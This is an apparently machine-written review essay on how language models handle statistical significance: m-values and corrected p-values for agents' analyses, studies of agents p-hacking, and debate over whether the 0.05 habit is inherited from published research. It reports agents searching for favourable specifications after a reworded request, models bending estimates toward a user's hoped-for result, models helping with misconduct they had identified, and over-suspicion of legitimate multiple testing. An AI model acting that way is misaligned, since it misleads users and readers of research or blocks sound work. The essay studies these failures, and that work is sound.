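An experimenter could distinguish between the remaining explanations by giving one model the same pair of opposite beliefs under four conditions. The model would either fix its plan in advance or revise it after each round, and would report either every estimate or just one.

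### Measuring the search afterwards

Miao and colleagues propose a number to report alongside the p-value. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, measures how unusual a result is among the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would give. If T is the z-score from a randomly chosen analysis and t is the reported one, then

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t).

An m-value describes how a result compares with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is based on repeating the same analysis on hypothetical new data. To estimate m-values for the immigration question, the researchers collected 4,392 models that had passed AI review, from agents with positive, negative and no stated beliefs, at a cost of about $100. One human analysis had a z-score of −12.2, or a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. About 1.5% of the agents' models had a z-score at least that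 low, so its m-value was 0.03.

If human teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among statistically significant human results it was 40%. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. But people may also just analyze data differently from agents, and about a fifth of the human analyses used model types the agents never tried.

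An unusual analysis can also be the best one, if most analysts make the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the m-value depends on the agents, personas and prompts. Adding more agents with strong beliefs would probably widen the range of results and make an extreme claim look more ordinary. However, rebuilding the collection with Codex changed only 7% of the classifications at 0.05.

Gunsilius and colleagues try to correct the p-value itself. They asked four agents for one compelling finding in simulated data with no effects, and the agents reported p-values of 0.05 or less between 54% and 98% of the time. An analyst would have to pick the lowest p-value from about 15 to 76 independent tests to get p-values that low as often. Some agents applied their own corrections, but these didn't solve the problem because the agents had already used the data to decide which tests to count.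 If an agent looks at twenty charts, tests the three most promising patterns and corrects for three tests, the correction is too small.

Their alternative is to replay the agent. They draw many smaller samples from the original data and run the agent's final code on each, which shows where its chosen analysis does at least as well as it did originally. Then they restart the agent on samples of both kinds and count how often it picks the same analysis. If it does so in a share a of the favourable samples and a share b of the others, then

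corrected p = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent picks the analysis again in 60% of favourable samples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085. If the agent picks it equally often in both groups, the p-value stays at 0.03.

In simulations, the correction brought false positives back to about 5%. It also detected selection that an agent had tried to avoid. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that the user wrote the prompt before seeing any results. If the user reads the answer and asks for another try, this adds selection that replaying the agent can't measure.

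The two methods can give conflicting results. An agent that always runs the same unusual analysis needs no correction to its p-value, but it may get a very small m-value. If a chance pattern shows up in nearly every reasonable analysis, the m-value will be large even though the finding is false.

Most of these checks use the same 0.05 threshold whose misuse they are meant to catch. Miao and colleagues flag m-values below 0.05, Gunsilius and colleagues aim for a 5% error rate, and Bertran and colleagues' auditor looks for p-values judged at an alpha of 0.05, though it also marks down verdicts that rest only on p < 0.05. Rewolinski and colleagues also use an alpha of 0.05 when they test whether an agent's average score exceeds 50. A dataset on gender and mortgage approvals passed this test with an average of 53.5 and a p-value of 0.023. At an alpha of 0.01 it would have failed, and seven of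 the eleven datasets would have failed a check instead of six. With 50 runs instead of 100 and the same spread of scores, the p-value would have been about 0.07. An average barely above 50 can therefore pass if the agent is run enough times.

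## What models do when asked for a significant result

Suppose the district's gap had been 1.81 points, for a p-value of 0.07, and the superintendent told the analyst to make the result significant. The analyst could raise the threshold to 0.10 so that 0.07 passes. The analyst could instead lower the p-value, for example by switching to a one-sided test after seeing which group did better, which would halve it to 0.035. Or the analyst could keep both numbers and write that tutoring "shows a promising trend". A careful reader can spot an unusual threshold and can compare a description with the numbers. A changed p-value is much harder to spot, because the report looks the same as if the analyst had planned a one-sided test from the start.

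The threshold, the p-value and the description can all change in the same way when a user asks a language model for a significant result. Most experiments measure only one or two of the three.

### Agents that refuse an open request

The most direct test is *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, the data from four published political science studies that had found no effect or almost none. They crossed two framings of the research with four levels of instruction that increasingly pressed the agent to find a significant result. There were 640 runs, 80 for each agent at each level.

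Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents' estimates held steady under ordinary prompts and when the user openly asked for significant results. The agents refused the open request, calling it scientific misconduct. However, a reworded request led both agents to search for specifications with larger estimates.

The steady estimates are better evidence than the refusals, since an agent could object to p-hacking in its reply and still choose a favourable specification. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select supportive results, its average estimates also barely changed, although its verdicts flipped.

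How much the estimates grew in Asher and colleagues' experiment depended on how much freedom the research design left the analyst. The tutoring study can show why. Suppose pupils' scores from the year before, which also have a standard deviation of 10 points, explain a quarter of the variation in this year's scores. An analyst can control for the earlier scores or leave them out. Because the district assigned tutoring at random, the two groups had similar earlier scores, so this choice typically changes the estimated gain by only

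standard error × √(share of variation explained) = 1 × √0.25 = 0.5 points.

With four times as many pupils, it would be 0.25 points. But if parents had chosen whether their children got tutoring, the tutored pupils might have started 4 points ahead. A 4-point lead one year predicts a lead of about 2 points the next, so leaving out the earlier scores would add about 2 points to the estimate, however many pupils took part. In a study of this size, that is just enough to make useless tutoring look significant. Trying different analyses changes the estimate much less in a randomized experiment, although half a point can still make a borderline result significant.

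### How far refusal can be relied on

Asher and colleagues tested only two agents. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested sixteen models on many kinds of misconduct, but only in chat, with no data to analyze. It used 270 research scenarios on topics such as fabrication, plagiarism and peer review. Each scenario had one legitimate request and four improper ones, which ranged from the most to the least openly worded. The models, released between 2024 and 2026, refused 79% of the most openly improper requests but only 28% of the least open ones. Newer models mostly refused more often, but their refusals still depended on the wording.

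Refusal rates also varied with the user's apparent motive. Among the most openly worded requests, models refused 90.5% of those from users who seemed naive or misguided, 76.2% of those from users who intended outright misconduct, and 71.6% of those from users who wanted a shortcut because of pressure or convenience. A researcher who needs a significant result before a deadline is probably closest to the last group. However, these figures cover every kind of misconduct, so they don't measure how often models refuse p-hacking specifically.

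Failure to recognize misconduct explains only a little of this compliance. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?*, asked eight models whether helping with the same requests would be misconduct. The models said yes for 92% of the improper requests and for 91% of the least openly worded ones, yet they refused only 33% of the latter when asked to do the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of the improper requests it had identified as misconduct, and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

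The models called 92% of the improper requests misconduct, but they also called about a quarter of the legitimate ones misconduct, so the 92% overstates how well they tell the two apart. If one request in ten were improper, only about 29% of the requests that the models called misconduct would be misconduct. The false alarm rate is probably lower for everyday requests, because the legitimate requests tested here came from the same scenarios as the improper ones. Still, some of the apparent gap between what the models recognize and what they do must come from a general tendency to say yes when asked about misconduct.

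Simple instructions greatly increased refusals of improper requests. When Meguimtsop and Acuna told the models to assess each request before responding, the refusal rate rose from 58% to 87%. Reminding them of the principles of responsible research raised it to 86%. Refusals of legitimate requests rose only slightly, from 2% to 6% with the assessment and to 4% with the reminder. By contrast, McShane and colleagues' reminder about p-values had mostly made answers worse. This may be because a model can act on a reminder about misconduct by refusing, but still has to work out what the p-value means when told not to rely only on a threshold.

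Too much suspicion is also a problem, because a researcher who runs many tests and reports them all has done nothing wrong. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) paired 18 kinds of misconduct with legitimate tasks that looked almost the same. The 18 model variants averaged 86.3 out of 100 on the p-hacking task and 42.0 on its legitimate counterpart.

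The score averages three multiple-choice parts, so it doesn't mean the models rejected 58% of sound analyses. The parts are naming the type of misconduct, if any, from 19 options; choosing actions in hypothetical cases; and making decisions about supplied data. Across all the legitimate tasks, the models averaged 41.6 on naming and 89.1 on decisions about the data. Low naming scores can't fully explain the p-hacking result, because even if every model had scored zero on naming in that task, the other two parts would have averaged only 63, compared with 76 across all the legitimate tasks. The models were probably unusually suspicious of legitimate multiple testing, but the evidence comes from a single pair of tasks.

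Tripathi and colleagues also added messages from a named senior researcher who pressed for a particular action. The average score on misconduct tasks of all kinds fell from 74.8 to 68.8, and they emphasize that such pressure makes models comply with misconduct. But the score on legitimate tasks fell further, from 75.3 to 65.2. The pressure seems to have made the models worse at telling misconduct from legitimate tasks.

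### Models that know which answer the user wants

Many users who would never ask for misconduct still mention the result they hope for. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how this affects an analysis. They asked fourteen models about the effect of hospital mergers on prices, using simulated data with a known true effect. In the neutral prompt, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not. Most models ran 30 times with each prompt, and the Gemini models 15 times. The researchers then repeated all the runs with the same data relabelled as shops and revenue, for a total of 2,160 responses.

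The data covered 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, with monthly prices in six departments over five years. Merging eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three departments. The increases built up gradually, so the right answer depends on what the analyst averages:

| What the estimate covers | Correct answer |
|---|---|
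| All departments and all months after the merger, standard panel regression | 1.8% |
| The same, with a method designed for staggered merger dates | 2.2% |
| All departments at the end of the period | 4.17% |
| The three affected departments at the end of the period | about 8.3% |

An analyst could therefore correctly report anything from 1.8% to 8.3%, provided the report explained what the number covered, but reporting zero would be wrong.

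When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, the best models' estimates fell toward zero. The drop was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were also among the most accurate with the neutral prompt. When the user wanted to show an increase, estimates tended to rise. A single prompt produced these shifts, whereas Miao and colleagues' experiment on stated beliefs used ten rounds of revision.

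It's less clear how much of the shift was in the analysis and how much was in the description. Allen and Peterson counted every conclusion of "no effect" as zero when averaging the estimates. A model might get 1.8% with a p-value of 0.06 under both prompts, but report "a small increase" to the neutral user and "no significant effect" to the user who wants no effect. Its estimate would then appear to fall from 1.8% to zero, though the analysis was identical. The researchers recorded whether each response called the effect significant, but not the p-value or the threshold, so their data can't show how much each contributed. They do report that the stated wish changed the choice of methods in some runs, so the analysis also changed in those runs.

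Allen and Peterson's main conclusion is that accuracy and stability trade off. They suggest that a model sophisticated enough to see several ways of analyzing the data may also be better at working out which answer the user would like. That is plausible, but their measure of stability has a flaw that could exaggerate the trade-off. For each department, they calculate

(estimate with neutral prompt − estimate with "no increase" prompt) / estimate with neutral prompt,

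and then average across departments. In the three departments with no true effect, an accurate model's neutral estimate should be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives wild results. A trivial change from 0.2% to −0.1% counts as a fall of 150%, while a serious change from 8% to 1% counts as 88%. The most accurate models are the most exposed to this problem. The average estimates themselves also moved most for several of the newest models, so the shift is real, but the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

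Allen and Peterson argue that a model could help a user who writes "I want to show" by presenting its findings charitably or suggesting further analyses, while leaving the estimate alone. This is their answer to the objection that such a user has asked for advocacy, so a model that builds the case is being helpful. They compare a model that changes its estimate to a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 because the user needs a 5. The comparison is a little unfair, since this dataset, unlike 2 + 2, has several correct answers. But it does apply to a model that reports an increase to one user and no increase to another who has the same data.

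These results seem to conflict with those of Asher and colleagues, whose agents held steady under much blunter requests. The models were closely related, so capability is unlikely to explain the difference, but the direction of the pressure might. Asher and colleagues pushed for significance where there was little or no effect, which an agent can usually deliver only by trying many analyses. Allen and Peterson saw the largest shifts when the user wanted no effect and there was one. An analyst can easily miss a real effect by running one crude test and stopping. An open request for significance also sounds like misconduct, while hoping to find no price increase does not. Testing these explanations would require pushing the same agents in both directions, on data with and without a real effect.

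Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on the models of late 2026, and the results are hard to predict from existing trends. In SciIntBench, newer models refused misconduct more often, but in Allen and Peterson's data, newer models gave in more to a stated wish. If both trends continued, models would refuse open p-hacking more often but also become easier to sway with a hint.

### When only the description can change

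In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave a model finished summaries of invented results, so it had no analysis to run and could not change the p-values. One summary contained a real effect. Another contained a significant difference that disappeared after accounting for the length of the study's responses. The other two showed no significant effect, one with 120 cases and the other with 24, which is too few to be informative.

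Each summary was paired separately with four instructions, which asked for a neutral description, complete honesty, the most persuasive positive interpretation, or brutal criticism that did not give the results "the benefit of the doubt". None asked the model to state anything false. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times, giving 480 responses.

A second model then compared each response with the correct interpretation and marked whether the conclusion about the data had changed and whether the tone had become more positive or negative than the results justified. The table gives the percentage of responses with a changed conclusion, then the percentage with a changed tone.

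| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Most positive case | Harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Difference explained by response length | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| No effect, 120 cases | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| No significant effect, 24 cases | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

When asked for harsh criticism, the model doubted a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. It argued that the effect might not be trustworthy because of the sample size, the suspiciously similar effects across different tasks, or the use of the same model as judge in the invented study, but it didn't invent a null result. Some of these criticisms are fair, and the user had asked only for criticism. A response was wrong, however, if it concluded overall that the user should disbelieve an effect with a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. A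 user who wants a tough review could avoid this problem by asking for the weaknesses and, separately, for a judgment of whether the effect is still credible despite them.

The model was much harder to push toward a false positive. When asked for the most positive case, it changed its conclusion about the real effect once and never changed its conclusion about the 120-case null. It also never misread the difference that response length explained, even though that difference had a p-value of 8.5 × 10⁻⁸. Balani and Panda take this as a sign that a confound in the data prevents distortion. The confound did keep the conclusion from changing, but harsh criticism still changed the tone in 83% of those responses. The results were also flagged as failing the check for response length, so if the model was shown that flag, it had little left to work out.

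Harsh criticism of the real effect and the most positive case for the 24-case result together produced 59 of the 88 changed conclusions. Harsh criticism of the 24-case result produced another 21. Balani and Panda say the first two combinations account for nearly all of the changed conclusions, but 59 of 88 is about two-thirds.

### Problems with the judge

All these percentages depend on the judge model, and its labels contradict each other. Balani and Panda define a tone-only change as a shift in tone with essentially the same conclusion as the correct interpretation, so a response with a changed conclusion can't qualify. Yet the totals in the table imply that the judge gave both labels to at least 81 of the 88 responses with a changed conclusion. The simplest explanation is that it ignored the word "only" and marked any change of tone. If so, the tone figures are still usable, but they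 don't show how often a model changed its tone while keeping its conclusion.

Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested or the judge, and they report no human check of the labels. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna did check their judge models, which agreed closely with the consensus of three people who labeled 1,000 responses. Allen and Peterson had a research assistant code 46 responses, and the assistant agreed with their classifier about statistical significance in 94.7% of cases. But finding a number or spotting a refusal is easier than deciding whether a cautious paragraph has overstated a null result, so neither check is strong evidence that Balani and Panda's judge was accurate.

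The reported p-values also need correcting. The value for harsh criticism of the real effect, 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁵, matches a calculation that takes the neutral rate as exactly 1 in 10,000. Zero changed conclusions in 30 neutral responses can't establish a rate that low, since a true rate of nearly 10% could also produce none. A standard comparison of 29 out of 30 under harsh criticism with 0 out of 30 under the neutral instruction gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The difference is still far too large to be chance, though it may be specific to the one summary of a real effect that the model saw.

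### Whether a confident null counts as yielding

The strangest result is the 100% for the 24-case study. When asked for the most positive interpretation, the model mostly declined to claim a positive effect and correctly noted the small sample. The judge faulted it for calling the result a clean or credible null, when 24 cases are too few to tell whether there was no effect or the study missed one.

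The model told a user hoping for a positive effect that there was none, and did so more firmly than the data justified. Balani and Panda point out that this is hardly what such a user wants to hear. The model may have overcorrected, responding to a prompt that pushed hard for good news by stressing that there was none.

However, the instruction also asked for the strongest case that the findings were important. A convincing null is more important than an inconclusive result, and much easier to publish. On that reading, the model did yield to the instruction by making the study sound more informative than it was. An experimenter could test this by asking the model only for positive signals in some runs and only for reasons the study matters in others. If confident nulls appeared mainly in the second group, that would suggest that the model was yielding.

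The judging of these 30 responses is also open to question. A separate judge model checked all 480 responses for claims of more meaning or confidence than the data supported, and it flagged only 5. An overconfident null is such a claim, so the two judges disagreed on at least 25 of the 30, even though they were checking for much the same thing.

The data allow for that disagreement. On one of the study's two measures, the score rose from 0.750 to 0.792, a difference of one case in 24, which is almost no evidence either way. On the other, the estimated effect was −0.072 (95% confidence interval −0.171 to 0.024), compared with +0.192 in the summary with the real effect. The small study therefore could not rule out a harmful effect, but it gave fairly good evidence against a benefit as large as +0.192. A model would have been right to report "no sign of a sizeable benefit on this measure", but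 not "no effect".

This experiment could not have detected a change in the threshold, because none of the p-values that Balani and Panda report lies between 0.05 and 0.10. A model that quietly switched to 0.10 would have reached the same conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues tracked the threshold and found that it almost never changed. A better test would be to give the model the district's p-value of 0.07, ask for the most positive case, and record whether the model kept 0.05, adopted 0.10, or kept 0.05 and described the result as "marginally significant".

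## Whether these habits are inherited from published research

Language models may use 0.05 because the people who wrote their training text did. McShane and colleagues suspected dichotomous readings for this reason, since researchers often misinterpret statistical results and models learn from what people write. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Published research treats 0.05 as a gate that results must pass.
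2. Models learn from that research.
3. Models show the same pattern as researchers.
4. Inheritance explains the resemblance better than the alternatives do.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, but it gets thinner further down the list.

### The gate in the published record

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to code 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals between 2010 and 2024. In a test sample, the model missed fewer features of the articles than trained graduate students did. About 40,000 of the articles used statistics, and 1.7% of those had abstracts that reported only null results.

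| Statistical articles | Any significant result in the abstract | Any null result | Only null results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All journals | 94% | 18% | 1.7% |
| Top three journals | 94% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Experiments | 95% | 28% | 3.1% |
| Preregistered studies | 93% | 39% | 6.3% |

Null results should be far more common than this. Briggs and colleagues assume that three quarters of political scientists' hypotheses are true and, using an estimate from earlier work, that a typical test has 25% power. At a threshold of 0.05, a test is then significant with probability 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20. In a study with five independent tests, the chance that none is significant is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

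Of 1,000 such studies, about 328 find no significant results and 672 find at least one. If all 672 are published, only about 12 of the 328 can be published without raising the share of abstracts that report only null results above the share observed in journals. A study with a significant result is then about 27 times as likely to be published as one without.

That figure depends on how often tests are significant. If half of all tests were significant, only 3% of five-test studies would have no significant results, and the filter would have to stop fewer than half of those. But even if every hypothesis were true, half of the tests would be significant only with 50% power, which is twice the estimate.

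Unlike abstracts, test statistics show which significance threshold affects publication. In *We Need to Talk about Mechanical Turk*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) collected 22,989 tests from business and economics experiments that recruited participants through Amazon's online task platform. They converted the results to z-scores. The most common scores were around 1.96, where the p-value is 0.05, and there were fewer scores than expected just below it. They estimate that a significant result was 4.61 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one.

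The sudden step between scores of 1.9 and 2.0 is much better evidence than the peak near 2, which proves little by itself. Honest reporting would also produce a peak there if researchers typically studied effects about two standard errors in size, but scores of 1.9 would then be about as common as scores of 2.0.

A field without a step may still be p-hacked, though. In a separate study of more than 12,000 tests from 25 top economics journals, Brodeur, Cook and their co-author found randomized trials much less affected by p-hacking than some other designs. Simonsohn (2020), in *p-hacking fast and slow*, disputes the conclusion that experiments are less p-hacked, because the amount of bunching depends on how people p-hack. Someone who adds one control variable at a time may gradually lower a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049, while someone who switches to an unrelated outcome can go from 0.40 to 0.01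 and leave no bunching.

Much of the filtering for significant results happens before a journal sees the paper. Briggs and colleagues cite a study of confidential submissions in which p-values already bunched below 0.05 when authors sent in their manuscripts, and peer review barely changed this. In an experiment that Brodeur and colleagues describe, researchers rated a study with a null result as less important, lower in quality and less precisely estimated than an otherwise identical study with a significant result.

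### What models could learn from it

Commercial developers rarely disclose all their training data, but it certainly includes a lot of research and writing about research. A model could learn two different things from that text.

Authors openly call 0.049 significant and 0.051 not, so a model that learns to predict their sentences could easily pick up the habit. It would find it much harder to learn which results get published. In the example above, it would read the 684 published studies but never see the other 316. It might come to expect that studies usually find something, and so lean towards positive findings itself.

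Agents don't consistently favour positive results. By default, the agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration experiment rarely declared the hypothesis supported. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that wrote two machine-learning papers, starting with marketable claims and then dropping them in favour of negative results, which surprised the researchers who read the logs. These are only two papers, and the agents that Liu tested on simulated investment returns did overclaim. Still, there is more reason to think that models have inherited the way researchers read p-values than that they have inherited publication bias.

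Besides published research, the models' training text includes textbooks, the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values and decades of complaints about 0.05. Models may still read results by the 0.05 convention just because it is more common in that text, but nobody has measured this.

The closest experiment on where such habits come from tested human-like biases, such as letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, rather than the use of p-values. Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a huge collection, and instruction training then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it to answer requests. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage gives models these biases. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times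 each on their own instruction data and three times each on the other's. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases.

Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 on a measure of how cleanly the groups separate, where 0 is no separation and 1 is perfect separation. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, and random grouping scored 0.01. Even the pretraining groups overlapped heavily. Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern.

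The experiment supports premise 2 only indirectly. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the results show that the pretrained model matters, but not that its training text does. Both are also small, older models, and developers now put far more work into the later stages of training.

### Where models and researchers differ

Language models resemble researchers in fairly specific ways. Both change their answers when the p-value crosses 0.05, do so less when asked for a decision, and cite significance when asked to explain their answers. But they also differ in three ways.

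The first is a change of wording in the question about cancer patients. Adding a phrase that limited the options to the people who took part helped several models but made little difference to researchers. If a model had copied researchers completely, the phrase would have made little difference to it too. But researchers may overlook the phrase because they skim, and a model can learn their habits without learning their inattention. The improvement does suggest that some of the original errors came from a misunderstanding, since the question without the phrase could reasonably be read as being about patients in general.

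The mismatch over beliefs is less convincing. Alizadeh and colleagues found that telling agents to oppose immigration hardly changed their estimates. They also checked how the agents' methods changed. Borjas and Breznau had identified eight analytic choices through which human researchers' politics seemed to shift their estimates, such as whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow. If the agents had copied people, the instruction would have shifted the same choices by similar amounts, and plotting the agents' shifts against the human ones would have given a slope of about 1. The slope was −0.11 for Claude Code and 0.25 for Codex.

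Alizadeh and colleagues say that both results rule out a strong copy of the human pattern. With only eight choices, the data support this for Claude Code but not for Codex, whose slope has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.0. Auspurg and Brüderl also dispute the human pattern itself in their reanalysis.

Miao and colleagues found the opposite. Their agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing politics, partly because people and agents with pro-immigration views both favoured flows. This resemblance isn't necessarily inherited. Flows tend to give a positive result in these data, so any analyst who wants one and can see the estimates will drift towards them. If the agents had copied a preference for flows, they would probably have differed in the first round, but they hardly did.

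Finally, Asher and colleagues' agents refused open requests to p-hack, although people p-hack often enough to cause visible bunching in published results. These refusals can be consistent with inheritance, because researchers hardly ever describe their own p-hacking in print and mostly condemn the practice when they write about it. A model that learned from their writing would condemn it as well. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the bunching reflects what some people do in private, and many of them might refuse if a colleague openly asked for misconduct.

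Together, the mismatches are evidence against the claim that models behave like researchers, but they are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that models learned from researchers to treat 0.05 as a boundary.

### Three rival explanations

A model might use 0.05 because the reader probably expects it. Someone who asks for an analysis plan probably has to satisfy reviewers, who usually expect 0.05. McShane and colleagues' questions also present each study as a summary from an academic paper, which encourages an academic answer. ChatGPT 4o described the 5% level as "conventional" in its explanations, which is consistent with following a custom.

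This explanation overlaps with inheritance, because a model has to learn from text what reviewers expect. But only a model that is accommodating its reader, rather than following an ingrained habit, should drop 0.05 for a reader who has no use for it. Accommodation explains the answers to the drug questions less well, because a physician who has to prescribe one of two drugs gains nothing from hearing that there is no difference between them, which is what Gemini 1.5 Pro usually advised at a p-value of 0.051.

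Another possibility is that later training teaches models the stated rules of good practice, which differ from what researchers do. The plans in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment fit this. In 90% of its runs, Claude Code planned to repeat the analysis with each country left out in turn, and in 45% it planned to use a method that gives reliable p-values when there are few countries. No human plan mentioned either. Some of that gap may exist because the human teams wrote their plans as entries in a form, and they also ran checks they hadn't planned.

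An agent can also follow the rules more closely when planning an analysis than when carrying it out. The agent that Gunsilius and colleagues replayed on the immigration data tried to limit its search, yet it still favoured its chosen analysis when the result was significant. Training on stated rules could produce this mismatch, although a person who knew the rules might do the same.

The models' wrong answers are mixed evidence that these habits come from published research. Textbooks warn that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect, but researchers often treat it as if it did. On the prediction question, the models followed the textbooks, choosing "equally likely" in only 180 of 36,000 answers and preferring "it cannot be determined". On the description question, however, they said in about 5,100 of 72,000 answers (7%) that the two groups had lived equally long, even though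 the summary gave different averages. Claude 3 Sonnet gave nearly half of those. No textbook rule recommends that answer, but papers often report "no difference" after a non-significant test.

The test format could also explain why the jump is so large. A forced choice can turn a tiny loss of confidence into a complete change of answer. Researchers had the same options, so the format may have exaggerated the jump in both groups and made them look more alike than they are. But nothing about multiple choice favours 0.05 over 0.03, so the jump's location must have another explanation.

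No theorem singles out 0.05 as the significance threshold, so a model that uses it without being told to must have got it from people in some way. It is still unclear whether the threshold came from research papers or from later training, and whether the model applies it out of habit or because it predicts that the reader will want it.

### Experiments that would separate them

The explanations make different predictions:

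| Explanation | Pretrained model, before instruction training | Same study, different reader | Model gives a probability instead of picking an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit learned from research papers | Already jumps at 0.05 | Keeps 0.05 | Drops sharply at 0.05 |
| Guess at what the reader expects | Knows the convention | Changes the threshold | Depends on the reader |
| Later training on stated rules | Little or no jump | Keeps 0.05 unless a rule says otherwise | Depends on the rules taught |
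| Test format | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Declines smoothly |

The easiest test would be to ask a model for the same plan twice, once for a journal and once for a hospital manager who has to choose a drug tomorrow and will never publish. It would be almost as easy to ask for probabilities instead of a multiple-choice answer. If the stated chance that Drug A is better barely moved between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, the multiple-choice format would account for most of the jump.

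Comparing a model before and after instruction training can mislead about where a bias came from. Itzhak and colleagues measured whether the believability of a conclusion sways a model's judgment of the logic behind it. On one version of this test, the pretrained OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, or almost no bias. After instruction training they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept the direction of their bias. This suggests that pretraining had set the direction and instruction training had brought the bias out, although the before-and-after scores alone would have made instruction training look like the source. A test with p-values would need the same swap, with one set of instruction data that teaches the 0.05 rule and another that never mentions it.

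A more direct test would use a model trained on text with another convention, and suitable models already exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one with an earlier cutoff. Fisher's book appeared in 1925 and psychology adopted 0.05 only from the 1940s, so these models should have seen little or nothing of the convention. Asking a modern model to pretend it is from that period would be a poor substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that pretending doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

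Unfortunately, the older convention was almost the same. Before Fisher, many researchers measured chance variation in probable errors, each about 0.67 standard errors, and treated a difference of three probable errors as real. That is 2.02 standard errors, or a p-value of 0.043. An experimenter would therefore need to present the same results in both units. If an old model's answers changed abruptly at three probable errors but not at a p-value of 0.05, and a modern model's did the reverse, each would have learned the convention of the text it was trained on. If the old model's answers changed abruptly at neither, it might not have understood the question.

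Modern text can also leak into the training data. When the 1913 model was tested on 2,344 dated historical events, it mostly kept to its cutoff, but the test couldn't rule out leaks. The problem is more obvious in the chat version of talkie because a language model judged its answers during later training, according to its model card, *talkie-1930-13b-it*. That judge could have passed on modern habits, so the version without chat training would be safer.

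In a cleaner experiment, researchers could continue training one copy of a small open model on real articles and another on the same articles rewritten to use 0.03 as the threshold, describing 0.029 and 0.031 as the originals describe 0.049 and 0.051. If the second model's answers then changed sharply at 0.03, that would show that research text is enough to set the threshold. It wouldn't prove that ChatGPT or Claude learned their thresholds this way, but it would make the inheritance argument much stronger. Nobody appears to have published any of these experiments with p-values.

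### A missing skill or an unexamined default

Knowing where a model got the 0.05 threshold wouldn't show whether it could choose a better one. The model might be unable to work out a suitable alpha, or it might be able to but never do so.

Allen and Peterson draw a related distinction between intelligence, the ability to reach the right conclusion, and integrity, letting the evidence alone determine it. Failures of the two are hard to tell apart afterwards, since people accused of bending an analysis often say they made an honest mistake. Allen and Peterson also suggest that a model may lack integrity because it inherited motivated reasoning from human text, or because training on people's ratings taught it to please them.

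A model may write 0.05 into every plan even when it can weigh the errors and nobody is pressing it for a particular result. But if Rudner was right that setting a threshold is a value judgment, a model that fills in 0.05 without weighing the errors makes that judgment by default.

Capable models often seem to have the skill. GPT-5.4 adjusted its medical referrals closely when told how serious each kind of error was, and Kucharski's agent corrected for its 25 tests as soon as he asked about them. A contributor to *outrunning your headlights*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complains that Claude keeps trying to write papers about improvements of 0.001, but adds that it usually notices the problem "if it bothers to calculate p-values". This is one user's impression, but it fits the other cases. Weaker models seem to lack the skill, since some adjusted in the wrong direction even when the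 prompt stated how serious each kind of error was.

If the habit is an unexamined default, a reminder can fix it, but a missing skill requires teaching or a better model. McShane and colleagues reminded the models what not to rely on, which didn't help, but they never asked the models to weigh one type of error against the other.

A simple check would be to ask the model to justify the alpha in its plan. The model had the skill but wasn't using it if this request alone leads it to an alpha that suits the consequences of error, and it lacked the skill if it gets there only after someone explains the calculation.

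A model might also calculate a threshold of 0.015 and still recommend 0.05 because the user's journal expects it. That could be good advice, provided the model includes both numbers in the plan and explains why it prefers the conventional one.
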